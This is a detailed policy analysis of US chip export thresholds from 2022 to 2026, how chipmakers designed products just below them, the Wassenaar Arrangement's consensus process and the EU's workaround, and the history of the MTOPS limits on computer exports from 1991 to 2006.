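Nvidia's A100 can do 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and its die measures 826 square millimetres. Its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992 and its density is 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.0. For the H100, Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion operations a second, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a technique that skips zeros. BIS ignores the gain from sparsity, so it counts half that figure, 989.5.

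| Chip | Trillion operations per second, 16-bit | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Links to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H800 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
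| Nvidia H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307.4 | 20,918 | about 2,400 | about 8.7 | 896 | 6,000 |

These are the makers' specifications for the server versions, except for the MI325X's area, which is an outside estimate for its 12 dies.

The H100, H800 and H200 have the same TPP and density, but those metrics don't measure memory speed or the speed of links between chips. The H800 has slower links than the H100, which matters when thousands of chips train one model and constantly exchange results. The H200 has faster memory than the H100, which matters most when a finished model answers questions.

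### October 2022: speed and links

Nvidia and AMD disclosed in late August 2022 that the US government had restricted their most advanced chips, according to Silicon UK's *Nvidia Offers Slower Chip For China That Meets US Export Controls*. Nvidia told investors that the restriction covered the A100, the forthcoming H100 and any later chip that roughly matched the A100 in both processing speed and the speed of its links to other chips. The restriction put $400 million of Nvidia's quarterly sales at risk, according to Fortune (2023).

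On 7 October, BIS (2022) published limits that followed the same pattern. A chip needed a licence for China if it reached both of these:

- 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) for all data moving in and out of the chip, not counting memory
- 4,800 for speed times bit length, the measure that BIS later renamed TPP

BIS would apply a presumption of denial to most license applications. The chip limits took effect on 21 October, 14 days after BIS released them. BIS seems to have drawn them around the A100, whose TPP was 4% above the limit and whose links ran at exactly the 600 GB/s threshold.

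The rules restricted a chip only if it reached both limits, so a chipmaker could avoid them by lowering either one. On 7 November Nvidia confirmed that it was selling the A800 in China, the first reported US chip made to fit the new rules, according to Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022). The A800 had the same TPP as the A100 but slower links, which Nvidia had cut to 400 GB/s. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Creates New Supercomputer Chip For Chinese Market* quotes the company as saying that the A800 "meets the US government's clear test" and that buyers could not reprogram it to exceed the limit.

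Nvidia, which had a head start because of the August restriction, also said that the A800 had gone into production in the third quarter. Even if Nvidia meant its financial quarter, which ended on 30 October, production began at most 23 days after BIS released the rule.

The H800 followed in 2023. The plug-in card version had links of 300 GB/s, half the speed of those on the H100 card, according to TechPowerUp. The chip was far faster than the A100, with a TPP more than three times the limit, but it could still go to China without a licence.

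Slower links between chips lengthen training because the chips wait for each other's results, but software can recover some of the lost time. DeepSeek, which trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, reported setting aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage traffic between chips.

### October 2023: density replaces links

BIS reviewed its rule and concluded that chips below the limits could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". On 17 October 2023 it announced new limits, which took effect on 17 November, according to Covington (2023), a law firm. The new rule dropped the links test, so no chip could escape by having slow links. For data-centre chips going to China, the limits were:

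| TPP | Density | What the exporter had to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,800 or more | Any | Get a licence, which BIS would presume to refuse |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Get a licence, which BIS would presume to refuse |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notify BIS and wait 25 days for a possible objection |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notify BIS and wait 25 days for a possible objection |

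BIS added the density test because buyers could otherwise have combined many small chips to match a restricted one. Three chips with a TPP of 1,600 together have as much processing power as one at the 4,800 limit. The density test applies only to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600, so if Nvidia cut an H100 into ten equal chips, each with a TPP of 1,583, none would need a licence. Linking so many small chips would take extra time and energy, which makes this gap less useful.

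A designer can lower a chip's density by making it slower or bigger. Chip factories can print dies of up to about 858 square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 needs a density below 1.6 to avoid every limit, which takes more than 1,500 square millimetres and so at least two dies. Just below 2,400, the density only has to be under 3.2, which one large die can achieve. The rule therefore made 2,400 the practical ceiling for a single-die chip that Nvidia could sell in China without notifying BIS.

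Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has a TPP of 2,368. Its die is as large as the H100's, but it runs at about 15% of the speed.

The rule exempted chips that companies neither design nor market for data centres, as long as their TPP was below 4,800. Nvidia then produced the RTX 4090D, a version of its top gaming card for the Chinese market, with a TPP of about 4,700, compared with about 5,300 for the ordinary 4090.

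Recognition time was 344 days, counted from Nvidia's confirmation of the A800. In that time BIS reviewed 43 public comments on 78 topics and consulted its technical advisory committees on the new measures. Procedure time was officially 31 days, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the limits took effect immediately for its data-centre chips.

In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned chip companies that if they redesigned a chip around a limit so that China could use it for AI, she would control it "the very next day". BIS took much longer to control the H20.

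### December 2024 to August 2025: memory and the H20

None of the 2023 limits counted memory, which often sets the speed at which a model answers. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory. For one user at a time, this gives a simple upper limit:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ data read per token

For a model with 70 gigabytes of parameters, the limit is 4,000 ÷ 70 = 57 tokens a second on an H20 and 3,350 ÷ 70 = 48 on an H100. By this measure, the H20, which Nvidia had slowed down for China, was about a fifth faster than the H100, which BIS had restricted. The H100 is faster when serving many users at once, because processing speed then matters more.

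BIS introduced its first memory control on 2 December 2024. It restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside the processor in AI chips, when the memory delivers more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre. A stack of HBM3, a common type at the time, delivers about 7. Companies had 29 days to comply. The control covered memory sold separately, which Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei needed for their own processors, but not memory already packaged with a processor, so it did not affect the H20.

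A Chinese designer could also hide its chip's capabilities from the factory that made it. The January 2025 rule on customer checks therefore required chip factories to presume that an advanced chip exceeded the limits unless an approved or authorized company had designed it, or the factory could show otherwise. BIS (2025) corrected the licence requirement for AI chips in that rule 29 days after publishing the rule.

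DeepSeek released its R1 model the same month. Within days, the leaders of the House committee on competition with China asked the White House to consider restricting the H20. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two.

Chinese distributors had begun taking orders for the H20 by 1 February 2024. Counting from that date, recognition time was 433 days. Procedure time was zero. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mainly for stock it could no longer sell and orders it had placed with suppliers.

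The US government reversed its decision within months. On 14 July Nvidia said that officials had assured it that licences would be granted, and in August the government began granting them under an arrangement to take 15% of the revenue. By then the Chinese government was discouraging companies from buying the H20. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales for August to October 2025.

### January 2026: a limit for approval

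President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security put this into a rule that took effect 38 days later, on 15 January 2026. The government had changed its mind about what to allow. No new chip or discovery had made the old limits inaccurate, so recognition time has no sensible starting point here.

Exporters still need a licence for chips that meet the 2023 thresholds, but BIS now considers an application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. It still presumes refusal for chips above either limit.

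The MI325X's TPP of 20,918 is only 0.4% below the 21,000 limit. AMD calculates the chip's speed from a peak clock rate of 2.1 gigahertz, and a rate of 2.11 would put it over. Its memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s is 8% below the limit. The H200 is about 25% below both limits. BIS names both chips as examples of what qualifies, and AMD had launched the MI325X in late 2024, so the most likely explanation is that BIS set the TPP limit just above an existing chip.

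BIS also made the limits harder to exploit. Under the 2022 rules, a chip escaped control by falling below either limit, but it now has to be below both to get the better treatment. The rule covers only chips that were commercially available in the United States when BIS published it, so a company can't design a new chip to fit the limits. An independent US laboratory has to test samples from each shipment.

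In total, a chipmaker may ship China no more than half as many units of a chip as it has shipped to US customers. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s in the United States, it could sell China up to 500,000, which together would have the same TPP as about 3.3 million H20s.

Under the rule, BIS will consider an application to send H200s to a company in Shanghai, but it presumes refusal if the same company wants them for a data centre abroad. In a May 2026 reminder about the older controls, BIS made clear that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies also need a licence.

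### November 2026: counting rented chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had known for years that Chinese companies could get around the chip limits by using data centres abroad. Its October 2023 rule cited credible reports that they were using restricted chips there, and asked cloud companies for comments. BIS released its rule on remote access 1,125 days later, on 15 November 2026, and the rule took effect four days after that. Shortly before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the new rule could help the Commerce Department answer its critics.

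The new threshold is 12 million TPP across a whole data centre for companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. That equals about 758 H100s or 5,068 H20s. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s had a TPP of 32.4 million, so renting an equivalent cluster abroad would now require a licence.

The threshold still allows large training runs. A TPP of 12 million is 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Chips just under the limit would take 154 days at full speed to reach 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, or about 13 months at a more realistic 40% of full speed.

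A data-centre owner could respond as Nvidia did and keep each site slightly below 12 million TPP. BIS tried to prevent this by counting "linked" data centres (sites that share work and copy data as a single system) together. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to check whether BIS would combine them and to consider whether to separate Chinese customers from others. Two unconnected sites could still rent out almost 12 million TPP each, although a developer would struggle to use both for one training run.

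The same rule gives chip factories fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer is below the limits. The remaining options depend on where the designer or its parent company is based.

The table compares the timing of the revisions. "None" means that no particular event made the earlier rule inaccurate.

| Change | Start of recognition time | Recognition time | Procedure time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
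| First limits, October 2022 | None | – | 14 days |
| Density replaces links, October 2023 | Nvidia confirms the A800 | 344 days | 31 days |
| Memory limit, December 2024 | None | – | 29 days |
| H20 restricted, April 2025 | H20 orders begin | 433 days | 0 days |
| Case-by-case review, January 2026 | None | – | 38 days |
| Remote access, November 2026 | BIS cites the problem | 1,125 days | 4 days |

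Nearly all the delay came before BIS decided to act. The procedure never took longer than 38 days, so speeding it up would have saved little time. BIS had no fixed date for checking whether the limits still worked, and the 2023 rule shows that it could know of a gap for three years without closing it.

### What the revisions did to sales and computing power

The early limits did not stop Nvidia's sales to China from growing. According to its annual reports, revenue from China, including Hong Kong, rose from $5.8 billion in the year to January 2023 to $10.3 billion the next year and $17.1 billion the year after. China's share of total revenue fell from 21% to 13% because sales elsewhere grew much faster. These figures include gaming chips, so they are only a rough guide to AI chip sales, but they suggest that many Chinese customers bought the chips that complied with the rules.

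The April 2025 restriction had a much sharper effect because Nvidia had no permitted replacement ready. After the US government lifted it, China's own policy held sales down, so BIS cannot assume that loosening a limit will restore lost sales.

The effect on computing power is harder to measure, since nobody knows how much Chinese developers would have bought without the controls. But the 2023 revision made legal chips much worse for training. A developer needs 6.7 H20s to match the TPP of one H800. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. DeepSeek benefits from appearing to do more with less, but its heavy investment in training efficiency fits his claim.

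Restricted chips have also reached China in large numbers. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimates the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, according to AIAIAI.FYI's news item *SemiAnalysis* (2026). An H100 uses roughly 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so this would be about a million H100s. The number would differ for other chips, and estimates of smuggling are uncertain. If the total is even roughly right, enforcement matters at least as much as where BIS sets the limits, because lowering a threshold from 4,800 to 2,400 would not stop smugglers.

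The firm also tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled in the first weeks after the November 2026 rule. Some of this business may return, because the 90-day grace period for existing services runs until 17 February 2027. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may train models in China and run them abroad, which would require less rented computing power in any one place.

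### Should BIS publish the number?

Critics of published limits can argue that a precise number lets chip designers remove only as much performance as they must. The H20 was 1.3% below the 2,400 limit, and the RTX 4090D was about 2% below the 4,800 limit. Nvidia built the H20 to stay below the limit for notifying BIS, even though notification would only have meant a 25-day wait and the risk of an objection.

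Keeping a threshold secret doesn't stop companies from designing chips just below it. BIS never published the limits behind the April 2025 restriction, but companies had to explain them to customers. The *Financial Times* reported that Intel had told Chinese clients they would need a licence for chips with memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s or more. Nvidia then offered China the RTX 6000D, with a bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s, which was closer to the unpublished limit than earlier chips had been to the published ones. Outside experts and smaller companies had to rely on press reports to learn the limit.

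Vague limits also cause problems for BIS. Without a clear test, exporters would either ask BIS about every chip or stop selling harmless ones. The 2022 rule controlled other products that "meet or exceed" the chip limits, without listing them. Companies complained that they could not tell which products this covered, and in 2023 BIS replaced the phrase with a list of product categories. Companies had also calculated chip speeds in different ways, so BIS wrote the TPP formula.

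A company that reduces a chip's performance to get just under a well-placed limit has done what the government wanted, so such a chip is not necessarily a failure of the rule. The 2023 limits were mainly meant to restrict the training of large models, and the H20 was a poor chip for that. They failed on inference, which they did not measure. The A800 was a worse failure, because BIS had let a company get under the limits by reducing the feature that mattered less.

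I think BIS should keep publishing its limits and make them harder to design around. The January 2026 rule does this best because it requires a chip to be below both limits and admits only chips already on sale. But the second condition will also go out of date. If a maker replaces the H200 with a new chip of the same speed, the new chip would face a presumption of refusal, so BIS will have to revise the rule again once the older chips go out of production.

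## Changing the Wassenaar control lists

BIS can tighten a chip limit on its own within days. A Wassenaar limit changes only if all 42 members agree, and each must then write the change into its own law. The members include the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, whose companies supply much of the world's chip technology. Russia is also a member. China is not, as the Japanese software vendor TIMEWELL notes in a column. Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips, is not a member either.

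The Arrangement dates from 1996 and succeeded CoCom, the body through which Western states coordinated export controls during the Cold War.

### The yearly cycle

A change starts when a member government proposes to the others that they add an entry, change the limit in an existing one, or delete one. Specialists from the member states then discuss the proposal in the Experts Group, which helps prepare recommendations for the plenary. Under the members' selection criteria, they consider whether countries outside the Arrangement already supply the item, whether members could control its export effectively, and whether they can describe it clearly and objectively. The plenary, in which every member has a seat, usually meets once a year in December and decides by consensus, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative. The Arrangement then publishes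 the new lists on its website, but they do not bind exporters until governments enact them.

The table follows the 2025 cycle through to EU law.

| Step | Who acted | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposals and technical discussion | Member governments, in an Experts Group chaired by the Netherlands | During 2025 |
| Adoption by consensus | Plenary in Vienna, chaired by Japan | 3–4 December 2025 |
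| Summary of results | Plenary chair | 4 December 2025 |
| Discussion of the matching EU update | Member states' officials in Brussels | 27 January and 21 April 2026 |
| Announcement of the new EU list | European Commission | 14 September 2026 |
| Publication | European Commission | 19 November 2026 |
| New list binds EU exporters | – | 20 November 2026 |

The 2025 changes had little to do with AI. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), members revised entries for lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. They deleted entries for certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems, which they judged no longer had military significance. The chair gave these as examples, so members may also have made smaller changes to computer or chip entries.

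The next plenary, chaired by South Korea, was due in Vienna in December 2026. No result appears to have been published by 5 December. In 2025 the chair issued the summary on the last day of the meeting, so the 2026 outcome should be published soon after the plenary ends.

If a government had proposed a new limit in March 2025 and nobody had objected, the limit would still not have bound EU exporters until November 2026. In those roughly 20 months, the largest training runs would have become 10 to 15 times bigger at the growth rate that Erben and colleagues give.

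### What the lists cover, and what they leave out

The dual-use list has entries for computers, electronic components and the machines that make chips. Its limit for computers is based only on calculations with numbers of 64 bits or more, under a formula that members adopted in 2005. AI chips get most of their speed from calculations on shorter numbers. Nvidia's A100 does about 32 times as many operations a second on 16-bit numbers as on 64-bit ones, so the formula greatly understates how fast a computer full of A100s is at AI work.

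The list covers lithography machines that print circuit patterns on chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, so the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of these machines, needs a licence to export them. It does not cover many of ASML's older deep-ultraviolet machines, although chipmakers can produce fairly advanced chips with them.

The lists have no entry that matches the US limits on AI chips, which BIS set outside Wassenaar, and none for AI model weights. They also don't cover renting out a computer to a foreign customer, because no listed item leaves the country.

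Governments keep their Wassenaar proposals confidential, so it is hard to establish whether anyone has proposed an AI-chip entry. The best evidence comes from the EU. Its own list now includes chips meant specifically for AI calculations, under the code 3A501.a.16, according to *Update to EU control list of dual-use items enters into force*, from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs. The digit after the letter in an EU code usually shows where the control came from, and it is 0 for entries from Wassenaar, as in 3A001. The AI-chip entry is in the 500 series, which trade lawyers at Pillsbury describe as EU-only controls in a note reposted in EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*.

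A group of Wassenaar members therefore wanted the AI-chip entry, but the Arrangement as a whole has not adopted it. *EU updates dual-use control list*, a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes the items the EU added in this way as blocked at the multilateral level. Somebody probably raised AI chips in Vienna, then, though any formal proposal may have used different wording.

There is no comparable sign of a proposal on model weights. Neither the 2025 plenary summary nor the published summaries of the EU's updates mention them. The United States, the most likely sponsor, dropped its own published control on weights in November 2026. Weights also fit the members' criteria poorly, because anyone can copy a file across a border and developers in China, such as DeepSeek, already release strong models openly. The Arrangement's general rules exempt software and technology in the public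 domain, so an entry for weights would probably cover only models that their developers keep private.

### How one member can block a change

Under consensus, a proposal fails if any member objects. Suppose that each of the 42 governments independently had a 2% chance of objecting to a given proposal. The chance that nobody objects is

0.98^42 ≈ 0.43

so more than half of all proposals would fail, even though each government was almost certain to accept them. If the members let a change pass despite a single objection, about 80% would succeed.

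In practice, members' objections are not independent, and experts can often reword a proposal until the doubters accept it. The consensus rule causes more trouble when one government is at odds with the rest. If one member always objects, nothing passes, whereas 44% of proposals would still pass if the members could overrule a lone objector.

Other members blame Russia for blocking updates to the lists. Hogan Lovells reports that Russia has used its veto to do so since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. In the explanatory memorandum to the EU's 2025 control list, *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), the European Commission wrote that the export-control regimes had adopted few changes in 2024 because Russia's behaviour made agreement difficult.

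Russia has not blocked every update to the control lists. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) says only that work on updating the lists had "progressed", but in each of the next three years the chair reported that members had updated them. The examples of updates from 2025 are mostly mature products, whereas the controls that EU governments added outside the Arrangement cover quantum technology, advanced computing and chipmaking. This difference fits the accusation that Russia objects selectively.

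However, the public accounts of Russia blocking proposals come from the EU and from Western law firms, and the chairs do not say who opposed what. The consensus rule also makes other objectors hard to identify, because a government with doubts about a proposal can stay quiet while Russia takes the blame. Members such as India, Mexico, South Africa and Türkiye have not joined the US chip controls, and some of them might oppose adding AI chips to the lists even if Russia left the Arrangement.

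### Adopting the same controls at home

Wassenaar members have always been free to control more than the lists require, so states that cannot get consensus on a control can each adopt it in their own law. The Netherlands and Japan did this for chipmaking equipment in 2023, after the United States pressed both to restrict sales to China. The Dutch rules cover some deep-ultraviolet machines that the Wassenaar list does not.

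The EU members France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden adopted national lists of emerging technologies. Hogan Lovells warns that these lists may differ in wording, legal form and coverage. An exporter with offices in several of these countries might need a licence for the same machine in one but not in the others, and a buyer could look for the country with the weakest list.

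EU law offers a partial remedy. Member states must notify the Commission of their national lists, and the Commission publishes a compilation, most recently in July 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026). Any member state can then choose to require a licence for an item on another's list. If the Netherlands listed a chip-testing machine, for example, Germany could require a licence for exports of the same machine without writing a new entry, but it would not have to.

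Controls can differ even after states agree on their purpose. Finland's national list has an entry for AI chips, 3A901.c, that is worded differently from the EU's entry, 3A501.a.16. Finnish exporters have to check a chip against both, using the EU code if the EU entry covers it and the national code if only the national entry does.

The United Kingdom went further and replaced three national entries on emerging technologies with a 500 series to match the EU's, according to Baker McKenzie's *EU and UK update their respective dual-use export control lists*. The British government wanted to avoid different rules in Great Britain and Northern Ireland, where the EU list applies.

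### The EU's 2025 list

The EU is not a member of Wassenaar, although 26 of its 27 states are (Cyprus is the exception). It turns Wassenaar decisions into law through a delegated act that replaces its list of dual-use items, Annex I of the 2021 Dual-Use Regulation. The Commission would use the same kind of act to change the AI Act's compute threshold, but the objection period would be three months instead of two.

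Article 17(1) of the regulation lets the Commission change the list only in line with commitments that member states have accepted in the international export-control regimes or by treaty. While Russia blocked an item, there seemed to be no commitment for the Commission to follow. In a January 2024 White Paper, the Commission named a delegated act under the same article as a possible way around the problem, as Mondaq's *EU updates dual-use export control list* recounts.

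The member states supplied the missing commitment themselves, informing the Commission on 23 May 2025 that they had all accepted, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", commitments to control additional items. In its memorandum, the Commission interprets Article 17(1) as including commitments that members have made but that the Arrangement has not yet put on its list. An exporter could challenge that interpretation in court, because lawmakers may not have meant to include promises among only some of a regime's members. This route still required unanimity, but only among the 27 member states, which do not include Russia.

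The Commission sent the documents to Parliament and the Council on 5 June, consulted the member states' experts on 12 June and adopted the act on 8 September. Neither Parliament nor the Council objected. The Commission published the act on 14 November, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*, and it took effect the next day.

The new list combined the changes the regimes had agreed in 2024 with the items Russia had blocked. According to the law firm CMS, the additions for chipmaking cover tools that deposit thin layers of material, etching equipment, electron microscopes for inspecting wafers, and masks for EUV lithography. The update also covered advanced computing chips. It brought the EU's controls closer to those of the United States, which had already adopted many of them, according to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission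 Revises Dual-Use List* (2025).

#### How long it took

The changes that all 42 states had accepted took 345 days to bind EU exporters, counting from the end of the 2024 plenary on 5 December 2024. The blocked items took 176 days from the member states' commitment in May and 661 days from the White Paper, 485 of which passed before the commitment.

The delay for agreed changes has been nearly the same for three years in a row. The European Commission gives its dates for the first two lists in its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). The plenary dates are in the chairs' annual statements, including the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2023 Outcomes* (2023) and *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024).

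| End of plenary | Commission adopts or announces the EU list | Publication | Days from plenary to Commission | Days from Commission to publication | Total days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 November 2023 | 5 September 2024 | 7 November 2024 | 280 | 63 | 343 |
| 5 December 2024 | 8 September 2025 | 14 November 2025 | 277 | 67 | 344 |
| 4 December 2025 | 14 September 2026 | 19 November 2026 | 284 | 66 | 350 |

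About four-fifths of the time it takes to update the EU list passes before the Commission acts. The Arrangement has already decided which of its items to control and at what level, so the work in this period should mostly be drafting. For the 2026 list, officials had a first working paper within eight weeks of the plenary and a revised one in April, according to the Austrian Parliament's *2026 Update of the EU Dual Use Control List* (2026), but the Commission did not announce the list until September. The process is slow partly because the Commission waits to combine the decisions of several regimes and replaces the whole annex each time, which in some recent versions runs to more than 250 pages.

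The Commission can work much faster. On 3 May 2022 it adopted a delegated act under the same regulation that removed Russia from the destinations covered by the EU's general export permits, and published it the next day. That act was only three pages long and was a response to the war in Ukraine. A short act for a single urgent chip entry might be nearly as quick if member states had already agreed on the wording.

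The United States has not always been much quicker with Wassenaar decisions. On 7 September 2006, about nine months after the December 2005 plenary, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enacted most of the plenary's changes in *December 2005 Wassenaar Arrangement Plenary Agreement Implementation* (2006). The Commission now takes roughly as long to adopt an act, but the American rule took effect on publication, with no objection period. This example is 20 years old and may not describe BIS today, but it suggests that an agency takes most of a year to enact an agreed list when nothing forces it to hurry.

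The delay between agreeing a change to the Wassenaar lists and enacting it matters because it varies between states. If the United States takes nine months and the EU eleven and a half, a European company can keep exporting a newly listed item without a licence for more than two months after its American competitor has to apply for one.

#### The 2026 update

The Commission used the same route again in 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the latest list combines the 2025 decisions of Wassenaar and two other regimes with further commitments that EU states accepted as Wassenaar members. The list took effect on 20 November 2026, 351 days after the plenary ended.

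Its additions for chips are in the 500 series. AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from an export-control software company, lists equipment for EUV lithography, cleaning single wafers, and depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, two metals that chipmakers use in the finest wiring. The Commission also extended the list of controlled integrated circuits. The Brussels Times reports that the new items include advanced computing chips with one or more digital processing units.

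The chipmaking and AI-chip entries in both updates therefore come mainly from the EU's workaround. The plenary's own 2025 decisions mostly concerned other goods.

### Is consensus worth keeping?

Deciding by consensus has advantages over majority voting. Members make their own licensing decisions, so a government that lost a vote could list the item and then approve every export application, and the majority's decision might change little. A government that has accepted a control is more likely to enforce it, and its exporters are less likely to complain that foreign competitors can sell freely.

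Recent friction over chips supports this argument. At the end of November 2026, the EU told Washington not to make Europe follow US restrictions on chip sales to China, according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026). European governments had just unanimously agreed to widen their own chipmaking controls, but were unwilling to adopt another government's rules.

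Lists that change slowly are also predictable. Companies know that Wassenaar changes come at most once a year, after long technical discussion, and that the EU list usually follows the next autumn. By contrast, BIS and the Commerce Department reversed three major measures within four months of issuing them. A rule that needs 42 governments to agree is hard to reverse suddenly. Manufacturers of products that change slowly, such as lasers or machine tools, may gain more from that stability than they lose from an outdated limit.

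The case for consensus is weaker for AI. Chips and models change a great deal in the 20 months that an uncontested amendment takes, and consensus slows the loosening of controls as much as the tightening. If members want to raise a limit because ordinary office computers have passed it, one objection can keep the old limit in place. The compliance argument for consensus is also weaker when the objector is a state that most other members would not trust to apply the control. If Russia had agreed to list AI chips, that would have added little to enforcement because Russian companies do not supply them.

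The EU's approach keeps much of the benefit of consensus, because every government that must enforce a control has agreed to it. But it depends on the right states taking part. For chipmaking tools, the most important states are the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, all Wassenaar members that have already imposed controls. Chen and Tozzi (2026), in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, argue that the United States must rally its partners to keep such equipment from China. An agreement among the supplier states would do more to achieve this than another attempt to add an entry that all 42 members accept.

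AI chips are different, because American companies design most of the best ones and US rules already reach advanced chips made abroad with US technology. The difficulty is keeping the chips from being passed on after the first sale, which often happens in countries outside the Arrangement. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a new licence requirement for five countries, none of which is a member. The United States relies on pressure with such countries. In the same rule, BIS warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status under US export controls.

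## Replacing a measure that has stopped working: computer controls, 1991 to 2006

The Wassenaar limit for computers, which counts only 64-bit calculations, replaced one based on an older measure, MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). The US Commerce Department used MTOPS from 1991 to April 2006 to decide which computers needed an export licence, and US officials raised the main limit about a thousandfold in that time. No fixed-number rule for AI has been in use for nearly as long.

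A computer's MTOPS figure was its composite theoretical performance, a peak speed that manufacturers calculated from the design. The formula covered operations on numbers of different lengths and combined the ratings of all the processors in a machine. It did not account for how fast the machine fetched data from memory or moved it between processors.

MTOPS replaced an earlier measure, floating-point operations per second. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, recounts that Congress defined a supercomputer in 1988 by that measure alone, with a threshold of 160 million. Manufacturers had lobbied for a precise definition because the Defense Department was holding up sales of ordinary business machines.

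### A limit that rose a thousandfold

The first two rows of the table give the official definition of a supercomputer. The later rows give the level above which civilian buyers in "tier 3" countries, including China, Russia and India, needed a US licence. Military buyers there had a lower limit until August 2000.

| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1992 | 195 | – |
| Autumn 1993 | 2,000 | 10.3 times |
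| January 1996 | 7,000 | 3.5 times |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 times |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 times |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 times |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 times |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 times |

Most of these figures come from McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress. They add that Japan, the other main maker of supercomputers, protested against the 1993 increase and accepted a level of only 1,500 MTOPS. The United States used 1,500 as its licensing level until 1996.

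The limit of 195 was out of date almost at once. By 1993, according to Johnston, it was restricting sales of workstations, the powerful desktop machines that engineers used. Ordinary personal computers were catching up too.

| Date | Ordinary machine | Its rating (MTOPS) | Limit at the time | Limit ÷ rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1991–92 | Desktop with an Intel 386 chip | about 6 | 195 | 33 |
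| 1998 | Desktop with a Pentium II chip | 408 | 7,000 | 17 |
| August 2000 | Fastest mass-market chip | 3,000–4,000 | 28,000 | 7–9 |
| 2004 | New desktops | 6,000–12,000 | 190,000 | 16–32 |

From the 386 to the middle of the 2004 range, desktop ratings rose about 1,500-fold in 13 years, or 1.75-fold a year. A regulator who wants the limit to stay a fixed multiple of desktop speed, and will accept being wrong by a certain factor, can work out how often to revise it:

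years between revisions = log(accepted error) ÷ log(growth per year)

To stay within a factor of two of its intended level, the limit needed revising about every 15 months, or about every nine months for a factor of 1.5. The seven increases came about 16 months apart on average, which looks close to the right pace, but their timing was very uneven. Officials left the limit alone for three and a half years after January 1996, long enough for desktops to become seven times as fast at the average rate, then raised it five times in 30 months. AI rules would need more frequent revision. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the same formula implies that a compute threshold would need revising about every five months to stay within a factor of two of its intended level.

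Officials often based a new limit on the next product they expected to reach the market. In August 2000 they expected a machine with eight processors and a rating of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, so they set the limit at 28,000. The 190,000 limit accommodated a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips. BIS later took much the same approach with AMD's MI325X chip.

### What Congress added in 1998

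The increase of January 1996 left exporters to work out whether a buyer in a tier 3 country was civilian or military. Licences for high-performance computers fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, according to *Export Controls* (1998) by GAO, the audit agency of Congress now called the Government Accountability Office. It then emerged that US companies had shipped computers without licences to sensitive buyers in Russia and China, including 17 machines that went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998 and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million.

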